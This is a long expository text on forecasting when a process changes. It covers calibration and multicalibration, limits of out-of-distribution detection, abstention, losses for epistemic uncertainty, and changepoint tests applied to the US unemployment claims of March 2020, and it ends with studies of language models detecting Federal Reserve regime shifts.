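Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters on days that alternate between wet and dry. One alternates between forecasting a 100% and a 0% chance of rain and is always right. The other forecasts 50% every day. Both have a calibration error of zero, because it does rain on half of the days with a 50% forecast. But the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

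The Brier score is the sum of a squared calibration error and a remainder, which measures how mixed the outcomes are among days with the same forecast. Removing the calibration error takes no knowledge of the weather. Forecaster C in the earlier table of rain forecasters had a Brier score of 0.188, of which 0.038 was squared calibration error. Anyone could copy C's forecasts, replace every 5% with 10% and every 90% with 60%, and get forecaster A's score of 0.150. Foster and Hart proved that a forecaster can make corrections of this kind as the days go by, a procedure they call "calibeating". Reducing the remainder requires telling wet days from dry ones better than C does.

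If it rains on every odd-numbered day and never on even-numbered days, a constant 50% forecast is calibrated across all days but 50 percentage points off within each group. This is the reference class problem, since the same forecasts can be calibrated for one class and badly wrong for another.

One response is multicalibration, which means being calibrated within every group on a chosen list, even if the groups overlap. If "odd-numbered days" were on the list, a forecaster could no longer predict 50% every day unless the event happened on about half of the odd-numbered days. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) studied multicalibration as a protection against discrimination in predictions such as loan repayment and cancer diagnosis. It proves that for any list of large groups, some predictor is approximately calibrated on all of them and is only slightly more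 complex than a description of the groups.

But the groups have to be large, and somebody has to list them. Twenty yes-or-no features already divide cases into more than a million combinations, so a million past forecasts would leave less than one per combination on average. A group such as "cases after the rules changed" is also useless until some of its cases have resolved.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

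A structural break can make a model unreliable even when it has plenty of old cases. Suppose a classifier uses a company's accounts to predict whether the company will survive a debt crisis. The government usually rescues large companies and lets small ones fail, so the classifier has learned to predict that large companies survive and small ones fail, and it is right 90% of the time. A new government then reverses every decision the old one would have made. The accounts look the same as before, but the classifier is now right only 10% of the time.

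Now take any detector that looks at the accounts of n companies and decides whether to raise an alarm. It may also use the classifier's answers, its confidence and some random numbers. The accounts have the same distribution under both governments, and the classifier computes its answers and confidence from the accounts alone. Everything the detector uses therefore has the same distribution too, and

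P(alarm | new government) = P(alarm | old government)

A detector with a 5% false alarm rate will catch the reversal only 5% of the time. For every possible detector, the probabilities of a false alarm and a missed reversal add up to 1, which is no better than guessing without looking at the accounts. This holds for any n, so having data on a million companies instead of ten doesn't help. The classifier's accuracy can't be estimated reliably either, because any single estimate is at least 40 points away from at least one of the two possible values, 90% and 10%.

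A less extreme break also leaves no sign in the accounts. If the new government reverses a random quarter of the decisions, accuracy drops from 90% to 70%.

This result limits methods that estimate a model's accuracy from unlabelled data, meaning inputs without known answers. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed a simple one that does well on many benchmarks in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases above it matches the model's accuracy on those cases. If the model is 90% accurate on the old cases, 90% of them exceed the threshold. If only 70% of the new cases exceed it, the estimated accuracy on them is 70%. The method works when confidence falls along with accuracy. In the bailout example, it would give an estimate of 90% under both governments. Garg and colleagues proved that estimating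 accuracy in general is as hard as finding the best classifier for the new data, so every such method relies on an assumption about how the data have changed.

A common assumption, called covariate shift, is that the mix of inputs may change but the right answer for each input stays the same. This excludes the change of government by definition. It still doesn't determine the right answers for inputs that have no counterpart in the old data, so it would help to know which inputs those are.

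### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from the source that supplied the training data or from a new one. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues worked out when a system can learn to do this. The learner is trained only on familiar examples, then tested on a mixture in which an unknown share comes from a source it has never seen. Fang and colleagues call the task learnable if some algorithm approaches the best possible error rate as its examples accumulate, at a rate that holds for every pair of sources under consideration.

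Detecting new inputs is not learnable if familiar and new inputs can come from any pair of sources. Accepting every input avoids all mistakes on familiar ones, and flagging every input avoids all mistakes on new ones. Because the proportion of new inputs is unknown, a learned rule would have to match both results at once. This is impossible when the sources overlap, because an input that both can produce has no right answer without some idea of how often each produces it.

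The difficulty remains even if the two sources never produce the same input. Suppose the familiar readings so far are 1.2 and 1.3, and a reading of 1.25 arrives. It could be a familiar value that hadn't come up yet, or one that only the new source produces. More examples make the gaps between readings smaller but never close them. Fang and colleagues proved that the task remains impossible here for the usual kinds of classifier, and *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extended this to classifiers of any kind. If a share α of the inputs is new, no learner can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α). When a tenth of the inputs are new, that limit is 9%, compared with 10% for a rule that accepts every input.

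Garov and Chaudhuri then added assumptions one at a time to see which make learning possible. In every row of the table, the two sources never produce the same input.

| Further assumption | Can a detector learn the task? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| The sources are at least a known distance apart | Yes, by accepting whatever lies within that distance of a training example |
| The density of one source changes smoothly, at a known maximum rate | Yes, by accepting small regions around the examples or regions where they are dense |
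| The familiar region is convex, so it contains every point between two of its points | No, with two or more dimensions |
| The familiar region is convex and the familiar inputs have a density | Yes, by accepting whatever lies between training examples |

Convexity alone fails because nearly all the familiar inputs could lie exactly on the edge of a circle, and the shape formed by joining any finite number of them misses almost all of that edge. A "yes" in the table means only that the learner will eventually reach its target accuracy. Saying in advance how many examples this takes also requires knowing a limit on the size of the familiar region, and in the last row even that is not enough.

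These results fit what engineers see in practice. Detectors trained on handwritten digits can pick out photographs, which are far from any digit. It is harder to tell apart two collections of small photographs with similar content, and Fang and colleagues leave open when this is possible. They conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm".

A further proof shows that standard neural networks can learn the task when familiar and unfamiliar inputs come from non-overlapping sources if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Prompts technically meet this condition, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens. In the worst case, a learner would need to see most of the familiar ones.

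An unfamiliar input also differs from a situation without a reference class. A question about tomorrow's rain written in a rare dialect may be far from anything in the training data, yet weather records cover it. A question about the lunar authority has no reference class, but it might pass as familiar because it uses ordinary words in an ordinary order.

### Abstaining with a guarantee

Some positive results allow any test inputs. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, let the system abstain and assumed that the true rule belongs to a known family. Under that assumption, an input can be far from all the training data and still have a certain answer. Suppose that a machine part works only within some range of temperatures, and that in the training data it failed at 5 degrees, worked from 10 to 50 and failed at 55. Nobody tested it at 300 degrees, but every range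 that fits the data implies that it would fail there, so the system can safely predict failure. If the training data had stopped at 50 degrees, a range ending at 51 and one ending at 400 would both fit, so the system should abstain at 300.

The algorithm applies this idea to a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs:

1. It picks a rule from the family that fits all the training data.
2. It looks for a rival rule that fits the training data equally well but disagrees with the first on more than, say, 1% of the test inputs.
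3. It abstains wherever the two disagree and searches again among the remaining inputs, until there is no such rival.

When the search ends, no possible rival differs from the system's answers on more than 1% of the batch. The true rule is one of these rivals, so the system has answered at most 1% of the batch wrongly. This holds even if an adversary who knows the algorithm picks the inputs. The system also rarely abstains on familiar inputs, because all the rivals match its answers on the training data.

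The drawback is that nothing limits how often the system abstains on unfamiliar cases. If the training data don't cover the kind of case in a batch, the system may abstain on the whole batch. A hospital could accept this if doctors were available to take the remaining cases, but a forecaster whose questions are all new would find the system useless.

The assumptions matter more. The basic version requires training labels without errors and a true rule that stays the same, which the change of government violates. The old rule still fits the old data perfectly, so the system would give wrong answers with full confidence. The family of rules must also be fairly simple, as measured by its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. The error bound is roughly √(d/n) for n training examples, ignoring a logarithmic factor. For temperature ranges,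 d is 2, and 20,000 examples give a bound of 1%. If d were a billion, a reasonable figure for a large neural network, reaching the same bound would take about ten trillion labelled examples.

### Why single outcomes reward false certainty

Developers might try to train a model to report its epistemic uncertainty. In one popular approach, the model outputs a distribution over probabilities instead of a single probability. It would put all the weight on 50% for a coin known to be fair, but spread the weight between 0% and 100% for a draw from Ellsberg's Urn I, which has an unknown mix of red and black balls. A wider distribution is supposed to indicate greater epistemic uncertainty.

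Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, showed that the usual ways of training such models don't produce honest widths. One method is to average an ordinary loss over the distribution. With the Brier score, if the distribution has mean m and variance v and the outcome is y, the average is

(m − y)² + v

The variance can only add to the loss. For Urn I, spreading the weight evenly gives an average loss of 0.25 + 0.083, while putting it all on 50% gives 0.25. The model therefore learns to report false certainty. After seven heads in ten tosses, it would put all its weight on a chance of heads of exactly 70%, just as it would after 7,000 heads in 10,000.

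Other methods add a penalty for moving away from an even spread, and the designer chooses its weight, λ. Bengs and colleagues simulated tosses of a fair coin and measured how uncertain the best-scoring distribution was, on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to 9.97 (an even spread).

| Penalty weight λ | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 4.87 | 1.58 |
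| 10 | 9.96 | 8.19 | 4.87 |

In the middle row, uncertainty shrinks as it should when evidence comes in. But the data give no reason to prefer 0.1 to 10, so the reported uncertainty after a given number of tosses depends largely on which value the designer chooses. Bengs and colleagues proved that the method fails when λ is too small or too large, but their proofs don't rule out a range in between where it works.

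In a second paper, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, looked for any loss that would do for these distributions what proper scoring rules do for single probabilities. They ruled out two broad kinds of loss and acknowledged that the two don't cover every case. A weaker conclusion, that no loss can make the honest report the single best one in every case, follows directly from their definitions. Suppose a model's beliefs about a draw have mean m. If it reports a distribution R, its expected loss is

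m × loss(R, red) + (1 − m) × loss(R, black)

The expected loss depends on the mean of the model's beliefs, not their width. The mean is 50% for both Urn I and Urn II, although only Urn II is known to hold 50 balls of each colour. Every possible report therefore has the same expected loss for both urns, so the same report is best for both.

A loss on pairs of draws from the same urn could reward a model for distinguishing the urns. If one replaces the ball after each draw, the chance of drawing red twice from Urn II is a quarter. For Urn I it is about a third if every mix is equally likely, because in some of those mixes nearly all the balls are red. But the lunar authority will provide only one draw, so this loss could not be computed in its case.

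Language models also learn mainly from single outcomes, since a text shows only one continuation of each passage. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) divides a model's uncertainty about the next token into two parts. The aleatoric part is the uncertainty that an ideal model would still have, and the epistemic part is the distance between the ideal model's predictions and the actual model's. Nobody has the ideal model, so the epistemic part can only be estimated indirectly.

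Good calibration also doesn't separate chance from ignorance. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports tests on 45 versions of models from the Pythia, DataDecide, Qwen and Delphi families. Recalibrating them improved their loss on held-out text by less than 0.34%, so they were already close to calibrated. A perfectly calibrated model's average uncertainty equals its total loss, but that total includes both chance and ignorance. Comparing several models can reveal some of the ignorance, but only where their predictions differ. If two bettors both say 50% for Urn I, comparing their answers doesn't reveal that neither knows the mix.

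*Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes that a language model instead assign belief to sets of tokens, so that it can express ignorance by leaving its belief on a large set. The paper calls learning such representations from ordinary question-and-answer pairs "an important challenge". Imprecise forecasts are also difficult to score.

Models can have trouble learning even ordinary probabilities from single outcomes. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75, treated each answer as a percentage, and trained a small language model on yes-or-no outcomes drawn with those probabilities. In one of two runs, the result was closer to that of a model trained on the true answers. In the other, it was closer to that of a model that had learned only the answer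 format. For real events, he therefore trained on prediction-market prices instead of outcomes, and his small model came closer to the market's probabilities than the much larger Claude Sonnet 3.5. Unlike outcomes, prices give the model a target probability. But a price for the lunar authority might only reflect the kind of conventional opinion that Keynes described, and the model would learn to reproduce the number without any indication of how little evidence supported it.

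### What news, tools and labels change

A model that reads the news can use more than company accounts. If newspapers report the new government's policy, the model's inputs differ under the two governments, and the two-worlds proof no longer fully applies. The more the inputs differ, the more this can help. If the change affected the news the model saw only one time in ten, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate could catch it at most 15% of the time. The model also has to work out what the article implies for a classifier it may have relied on for years.

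Asking for labels helps more. If the classifier is right either 90% or 10% of the time, checking five of its answers and going with the majority identifies the correct rate with 99% probability. Reliably detecting a smaller change, such as from 90% to 85%, takes several hundred labels, and in forecasting these may arrive long after the change. A system that abstains can request labels for just the inputs on which the rules it is considering disagree. Labelled examples of new inputs also improve out-of-distribution detection, but they don't guarantee that it will catch other kinds of novelty.

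Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, build this into their definition. They define epistemic uncertainty as whatever uncertainty the available experiments can reduce, where an experiment might be a search or a question to the user. One measures it by the expected drop in entropy:

H(answer) − average H(answer after the experiment)

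If a model puts the lunar authority's chance of survival at 50%, the entropy is 1 bit. If a leaked budget were equally likely to move that estimate to 20% or to 80%, the entropy would fall to 0.72 bits on average, a reduction of 0.28 bits. No document would reduce the entropy for a toss of a coin known to be fair. The model would therefore have a good reason to look for the budget but not to research the coin. But the 20% and the 80% are the model's own guesses about what it would conclude from the budget, and they may be as poorly founded as the 50%.

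Tools used at the time of answering don't remove the limit on second-order losses, because they don't change what a model can learn from single outcomes during training. But that limit applies to training a model to report how unsure it is. Whether comparable past cases exist is a factual question, and people can label the answers right or wrong. A model can search for earlier lunar authorities, find none and say so, and a developer can train it to do this reliably without knowing the true probability of anything. However, the mining company has to decide on its lease before any search could show whether the authority survives.

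## Detecting that a process has changed

New data on rain, loan defaults and layoffs keep arriving, so a forecaster can compare them with older data and look for a structural break. Statisticians have several tests for this, which differ in how much the user has to know beforehand and how much data they need from after the break.

### Finding a break afterwards

The economist Gregory Chow published a test in 1960 for users who already suspect a particular date. The user fits one model to the whole series and separate models to the data before and after the date, then compares the squared errors that each leaves (the residual sum of squares, or RSS):

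F = [(RSS whole − RSS before − RSS after) / k] / [(RSS before + RSS after) / (n − 2k)]

Here n is the number of observations and k is the number of parameters in each model. Suppose a series has 20 readings. The first ten average 5, the last ten average 6, and the squared errors around each half's own average add up to 10 per half, or 20 in total. A single average of 5.5 leaves squared errors of 25, so F is (25 − 20) / (20 / 18), or 4.5. If nothing had changed, F would exceed 4.41 only 5% of the time, so the test barely detects the break. The shift is about as large as the ordinary scatter of the readings, and detecting it took ten readings on each side.

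The date has to come from somewhere other than the series. An analyst who tries every date and keeps the largest F will find breaks in pure noise far more than 5% of the time. A date from outside the series can also mislead. Many people date the trouble in office jobs to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses US unemployment insurance records to show that the risk of unemployment in the most exposed occupations began rising in early 2022. If an analyst assumes the November date and ignores interest rates, which had started to rise eight months earlier, the launch seems to have had a large effect. Once the analysis lets interest rates affect exposed jobs differently from other jobs, the launch explains almost nothing more. A significant result at an assumed date shows that the data before and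 after it differ, but the process may have changed at another time and for another reason.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron worked out how to test for breaks at unknown dates. A computer finds the single date that leaves the smallest total squared error, then the best pair of dates, and so on. The analyst keeps adding breaks while each one improves the fit by more than chance would explain. Every segment needs a minimum length, because almost any model fits two or three points. *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues, 2026) describes software whose default minimum is 15% of the series. The method is useful for history, but because of the minimum length it can't correctly date a break that has only just happened.

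### Monitoring data as they arrive

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page introduced CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", for catching a change while it is happening. The user describes the old distribution, f₀, and the new one to watch for, f₁. Each observation x then gets a score, ℓ(x) = ln(f₁(x) / f₀(x)), which is positive if x is more likely under the new distribution. The scores go into a running total that can't fall below zero:

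Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + ℓ(xₜ)), starting from W₀ = 0

The alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold. Suppose that readings normally average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the user wants to catch a rise to an average of 1. If the distributions are bell-shaped, the score for a reading x is x − ½. Readings of 0.2, −0.4, 1.6, 0.9 and 1.3 would take W to 0, 0, 1.1, 1.5 and 2.3. W keeps returning to zero before the change because the average score is −½, then climbs once the average rises to +½.

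A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer wait. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) gives the rule that a threshold of ln(γ) keeps false alarms at least γ observations apart on average. For one false alarm per 1,000 observations or fewer, the threshold is ln(1000), or about 6.9. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the approximate delay as the threshold divided by the average score after the change, a quantity known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

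6.9 / 0.5 ≈ 13.8

The user can therefore expect to wait about 14 observations. A more sophisticated method wouldn't shorten this wait much. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, Lorden showed in 1971 that CUSUM's worst-case average delay is close to the best possible when false alarms are rare.

Halving the shift makes the wait four times as long.

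| Shift in the average | Expected delay at a threshold of ln(1000) |
|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 3 or 4 observations |
| 1 standard deviation | 14 |
| ½ standard deviation | 55 |
| 1/10 standard deviation | about 1,400 |

*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) proves a general version of this pattern. A monitor can catch any fixed shift in the average, but no single limit on the delay holds for all shifts, because shifts can be arbitrarily small. Lowering the threshold can shorten the delay but cause false alarms, as Xie and colleagues illustrate with a simulated series. The average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, a change nobody could see on a graph. A threshold of 2 happened to catch it after 60 observations. A threshold of 1 would have been faster, but it would already have raised a false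 alarm at observation 112.

The delays in the table also assume that the user set CUSUM to detect a shift of the size that occurred. If the average rises by 0.4 but CUSUM is set to detect a rise of 1, W still drops by 0.1 per reading on average, and any alarm is mostly due to chance. If the average falls, W stays near zero.

A forecaster can monitor her own calibration in this way. Suppose events to which she gives a 70% chance start happening only half the time. The average score per resolved forecast would then be 0.087, so she would need about 79 outcomes to notice. If a classifier's accuracy fell from 90% to 10%, as with the one that predicted bailouts under the old government, about four outcomes would be enough. She needs the outcomes because some changes don't show up in the inputs, but outcomes can take a long time to arrive. Collecting 14 of them takes about three months if they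 are weekly figures, but more than half a century if they are US presidential elections.

Bayesian online changepoint detection, which Ryan Adams and David MacKay described in 2007, assigns a probability to each possible length of time since the process last changed. Before each observation, the process has some chance of changing. If the observation fits poorly with the recent past, shorter times become more probable. The next forecast is a weighted average over all the possible times, so it relies less on old data after a change. But the user has to specify how often changes happen and what a new process might look like.

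Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed conformal test martingales, which test whether the data could equally well have arrived in any order. Each new value gets a rank among all the values so far, and if nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The test starts with an imaginary dollar and bets at fair odds that the next value will be extreme. If the process stays the same, no betting strategy makes money on average and the chance of ever turning $1 into $100 is at most 1%, so reaching $100 is good evidence of a change.

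### US unemployment claims in March 2020

Every Thursday the US government reports how many people filed new claims for unemployment benefits in the week ending the previous Saturday. In the 52 weeks to 7 March 2020, the seasonally adjusted figure averaged about 216,000, with a standard deviation of about 7,000. These and the following figures come from the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2020).

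On 19 March 2020, the US government reported 281,000 new unemployment claims for the week to 14 March. A forecaster who expected the same number the next week, and who set a 95% range from the past year's weekly changes, would have predicted roughly 265,000 to 297,000. The seasonally adjusted figure for the week to 21 March was 3,283,000, more than 400 standard deviations above the previous year's average. Using more history would have widened the forecaster's range, but it would still have been far too low, because the new figure was nearly five times the previous record of 695,000, set in October 1982 in a series going back to 1967. Unadjusted claims rose by 2,647,034, whereas the government's seasonal factors, which are based on earlier years, implied a fall of 2,815.

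Some of the tests would have raised an alarm a week earlier. The figure of 281,000 was about nine standard deviations above average. With CUSUM set to look for a rise of one standard deviation, that week would have taken W from 0 to 8.8, past the threshold of 6.9. W never got above 3.9 in the preceding year, so CUSUM would have raised no false alarms.

The Bayesian method would have reacted as fast. Suppose its user put the chance of a change at one in 1,000 each week and considered every new level from zero to a million equally likely. On 19 March, the odds in favour of a change would have been tens of trillions to one. Those odds are absurdly high because the calculation relies on a bell curve fitted to one calm year. The next week's figure was more than three times the highest level the user had allowed for.

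The conformal test would have been slower because it uses only ranks. Suppose each new value multiplies the test's money by 1 / (2√p), where p is the share of values so far, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new one. The figure for 14 March was the highest of 53, so it would have turned $1 into $3.64. A figure of 3 million that week would have had the same effect. The test would have passed $100 on 9 April, with the fourth release. That date assumes the test started betting in mid-March. An earlier start would probably have delayed it, because bets in calm weeks tend to lose money.

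| Method | What the user has to supply | First alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Chow | The date of the break | 19 March, if someone had already named the week to 14 March |
| Bai–Perron, with a 15% minimum segment | Enough data from after the break | Can date the break correctly from 21 May with one year of earlier data, or from 2029 with all data since 1967 |
| CUSUM | The old average and spread, and the shift to look for | 19 March |
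| Bayesian online detection | The old process, the chance of a change and the possible new levels | 19 March |
| Conformal test martingale | A betting rule and a target | 9 April |

All of these calculations treat the weeks as independent, which they are not quite, but a jump this large would swamp the difference.

### What an alarm leaves unknown

The alarm on 19 March would have correctly indicated that weeks like those of 2019 were no longer a good reference class for the next week. But it would not have provided another class or helped predict the next figure, 3.28 million. Only one observation from after the break was available by then, and it was a poor guide to the second.

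The second was a poor guide to the third. The Department of Labor later put the week to 28 March at 6,867,000 and the week to 4 April at 6,606,000, and the following week's figure was 5,245,000. Anyone who waited for the new process to settle before estimating its odds would have had no estimate during the months when it mattered most. Even if a process settles at once, the 14 observations needed to detect a moderate shift are too few to estimate the new odds precisely. The Bayesian method always produces a forecast, but immediately after a change that forecast reflects only what the user assumed about new processes.

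A model's good record doesn't protect it from failing when the process changes. In *Forecasting unemployment using Internet search data via PRISM*, Yi, Ning and colleagues (2020) tested a model that estimates the current week's unadjusted unemployment claims before the official release. They fixed its design at the end of 2016 and refitted it every week. From 2017 to 2019, its 95% ranges contained the true figure in 97.1% of weeks. The ranges were based on the model's errors over the previous year and typically extended about 27,000 claims either way. In the three weeks from 21 March 2020, its typical error was about 1.6 million claims.

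Yi and colleagues' model still did better than repeating the previous week's number of claims, which gave a typical error of 2.4 million. Two standard methods that used only past claims did worse than repetition, with errors 1.7 and 1.9 times as large. The model was helped by Google searches for phrases such as "unemployment office", which people were typing before their claims appeared in the statistics. Economists could also read about the closures. Bloomberg News' *U.S. Jobless Claims Surged to Record 3.28 Million Last Week* (2020) reports that their projections ranged as high as 4.4 million. They reached those numbers by reasoning about what was shutting down, not by counting similar weeks.

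A one-off case like the lunar authority has no series to monitor, and the question is closed by the time the outcome of its first year is known. Even when there is a series, the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that the old class still applies. W was zero on the figures up to 7 March, but by then anyone following the news had reasons to doubt that the next month would resemble the last.

### Language models that read the announcements

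A language model can read about a change before it appears in the data, so researchers have begun adding models to break detection. Yi, Mehra and colleagues (2026) tried this on the US government bond market in *Enhancing Regime Shift Detection Using Unstructured Data*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the minutes of 120 Federal Reserve policy meetings from 2010 to 2024, two consecutive meetings at a time, and asked it to classify each pair as showing a major pivot, an incremental change or no change. They told it to expect at most one pivot a year and to choose "incremental" when in doubt.

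A statistical test then checked each pivot against 14 daily series, including bond yields, inflation and market volatility. Much like Chow's test, it compared the fit of separate models for the 90 days before and after the pivot with that of a single model for the whole period. In parallel, a conventional detector identified possible break dates in the market data, and the language model judged whether the minutes from around each date could plausibly explain a break.

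The researchers scored the results against 26 known policy shifts, counting a detection as correct if it fell within 90 days of a shift. F1 combines the share of real shifts found (recall) with the share of detections that were correct (precision).

| Method | Shifts found | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's proposals, after the statistical check | 20 of 26 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Best conventional detector alone | 17 of 26 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
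| Language model combined with a detector of changing causal links | 23 of 26 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

The language model clearly added something here, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did about as well when used instead. The statistical check's contribution is less clear. It passed every date the language model proposed, including the three that matched nothing on the list, so the study doesn't show that it would catch a bad proposal. The check also needs 90 days of later data, which a forecaster doesn't have on the day. The list also favours a model that reads minutes, because most of its entries are Federal Reserve announcements. The model missed the "taper tantrum" of May 2013, when a speech by the Federal Reserve's chairman unsettled the bond market between meetings. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot detect shifts that nobody announces in text.

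They also report that the language model usually dated a shift to the exact day. But the Federal Reserve publishes its minutes three weeks after a meeting, so the model seems to have matched the date of the meeting rather than the date the minutes became public.

A larger worry is that the model may have recalled the answers from its training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was almost certainly trained on many accounts of 2010 to 2024 written afterwards. Minutes from December 2015 might lead it to recall that the rate rise that month was the first since the financial crisis, and that a new period followed. To avoid having a model grade its own work, Yi and colleagues had GPT-5.5 draft the list of shifts, then checked it against official sources. That doesn't rule out recall, because GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek were trained on the same history. The paper's discussion of limitations doesn't address this problem.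 Minutes from after the model's training, or from an invented central bank, would make a fairer test. Until someone runs such a test, the result shows that a model can pick out well-known turning points from contemporary documents, but not that it would recognize a new one.

In Lukassen and colleagues' system, ten statistical methods vote on where the breaks are, and the language model only suggests what caused them. They tested the system on seven series, each with one documented break, such as the changes in the Nile's flow after work began on a dam in 1898 and in LaGuardia Airport's passenger numbers after 11 September 2001. The vote found six of the seven breaks and raised four false alarms. A program that automatically picked one method per series found three breaks and raised one false alarm.

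Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1) then tried to explain the six breaks, and a fourth judged their answers. Ten of the 18 explanations were right. The models were meant to use knowledge from training, and the events were documented, so a score just above half is not impressive, though these models are now old. The researchers scored explanations only for real breaks, so they didn't test whether a model would reject a false alarm or invent a cause for it, which matters more for recognizing ignorance.

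A small demonstration comes closer, using a made-up company whose monthly users jumped from 175,000 to over 210,000 in July 2022, along with 30 irrelevant documents and one memo about a new product. The system named the product when it had the memo, and otherwise reported that the documents didn't explain the jump. Because the company was invented, the system couldn't have recalled the answer from training. But this is a single case, and the system only had to notice that the documents never mentioned a cause.

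### Detectors that learn from earlier breaks

A neural network could learn what breaks look like and react to the first signs of one. *LSTM-Based Detection of Structural Breaks in Property Insurance Loss Reserving* (Mbrice and Panigrahi, 2026) describes when such a network should react faster than an ordinary average. The paper is a research plan with proofs and has no empirical results yet.

Insurers must estimate how much they will eventually pay on open claims. The traditional method, called Chain Ladder, averages the growth rates of past claims over recent years, usually five. Suppose claims used to grow by a factor of 1.5 over some period, and after a hurricane they grow by a factor of 2. Two years later, the five-year average still includes three years from before the hurricane and comes out at about 1.7. The old data don't drop out entirely until five years after the change. Mbrice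 and Panigrahi prove that, under their assumptions, an LSTM, a neural network that processes data in sequence, adapts at least four periods sooner.

The result depends on the assumption that the network's training data covered conditions like those after the break. They write that a network trained only on calm years "has no basis for recognizing" what followed Hurricane Ian in 2022. Given that assumption, it is not surprising that the network can switch quickly, because it has already learned what to switch to. In effect, the break belongs to a reference class of earlier breaks, so the insurer faces a measurable risk.

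Their own plan shows how hard the condition is to meet. They would train the network on 2007 to 2011, tune it on five years without catastrophes, and test it on 2017 to 2023. They hope that data on hurricane intensity and sea temperatures will help the network recognize conditions it has not seen in the claims data. But they also note that Hurricane Ian set off a wave of lawsuits that delayed settlements in ways that did not fit any earlier pattern, and sea temperatures are of little use for predicting lawsuits.

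Pretrained forecasting models might meet the condition because their training data is so broad. Developers train models such as TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai on huge collections of series, and users apply them to new series without further training. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that three such models beat every conventional method listed on a large benchmark. But a model with a low average error can still forecast badly at a break. *Severe but Harmless* (2026) cites a study of traffic forecasts in which the error was 3 miles per hour on average but close to 11 during transitions between traffic regimes.

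*TS-Fault* (2026) compared 21 models before and after altering the structure of the data. TimesFM had the second-lowest squared error on clean data. After the alterations, TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai had the three highest average errors and had deteriorated the most relative to clean data. *TS-Fault* attributes this to the models' strong bias toward regular cycles, smoothness and series that move together, which helps until those patterns break. This explanation is plausible, but the alterations were severe, with errors rising by factors of hundreds, so the ranking may not carry over to milder breaks.

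How a method uses history also matters. *SynForecast* (2026) added a sudden jump of three standard deviations to artificial monthly series that were otherwise identical. AutoETS, a conventional method that fits the whole history, lost little accuracy if the jump was at least six months old. NHITS, a neural network that used only the last 18 months, did badly when the jump fell inside that window and almost as well as usual when the jump came earlier. The network therefore recovers only once the new regime has lasted long enough to fill its window.

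A forecasting model could in principle detect breaks by itself. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) proves that there are transformers, the type of network behind language models, that can find a change point in their input and adapt to it. The proof doesn't show that ordinary training produces one. The researchers also found that giving pretrained models information about change points improved their forecasts of infectious disease and of market volatility around Federal Reserve announcements, which suggests that the models had not made full use of such information on their own. The announcement dates are public in advance, so the user can supply them, as in Chow's test.

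In many of these comparisons, as in the study of Federal Reserve minutes, a pretrained model may already have seen the outcomes it is supposed to forecast. *Severe but Harmless* notes that standard benchmarks appear word for word in public training collections. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* recommends testing only on outcomes from after a model's training cutoff, which helps to prevent this overlap. A model that forecasts the claims of March 2020 well today may do so only because those weeks are in its training data, which would not help it forecast a jump that nobody has recorded yet.

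## Experiments on confidence when the questions change

A forecasting model that has memorized the claims of March 2020 would be safer if its confidence dropped in weeks that resembled nothing in its training. Researchers look for a similar drop in language models by training a model, or a method for measuring its confidence, on one set of questions and testing it on another. In these experiments, confidence is the estimated probability that the model's answer is right. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

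### Where a model's confidence comes from

A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Because this makes long answers look unlikely, researchers often take the geometric mean instead:

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets a confidence of √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6. Unfamiliar material can lower this figure because the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. But the model also spreads its probability when a well-known fact has several good phrasings.

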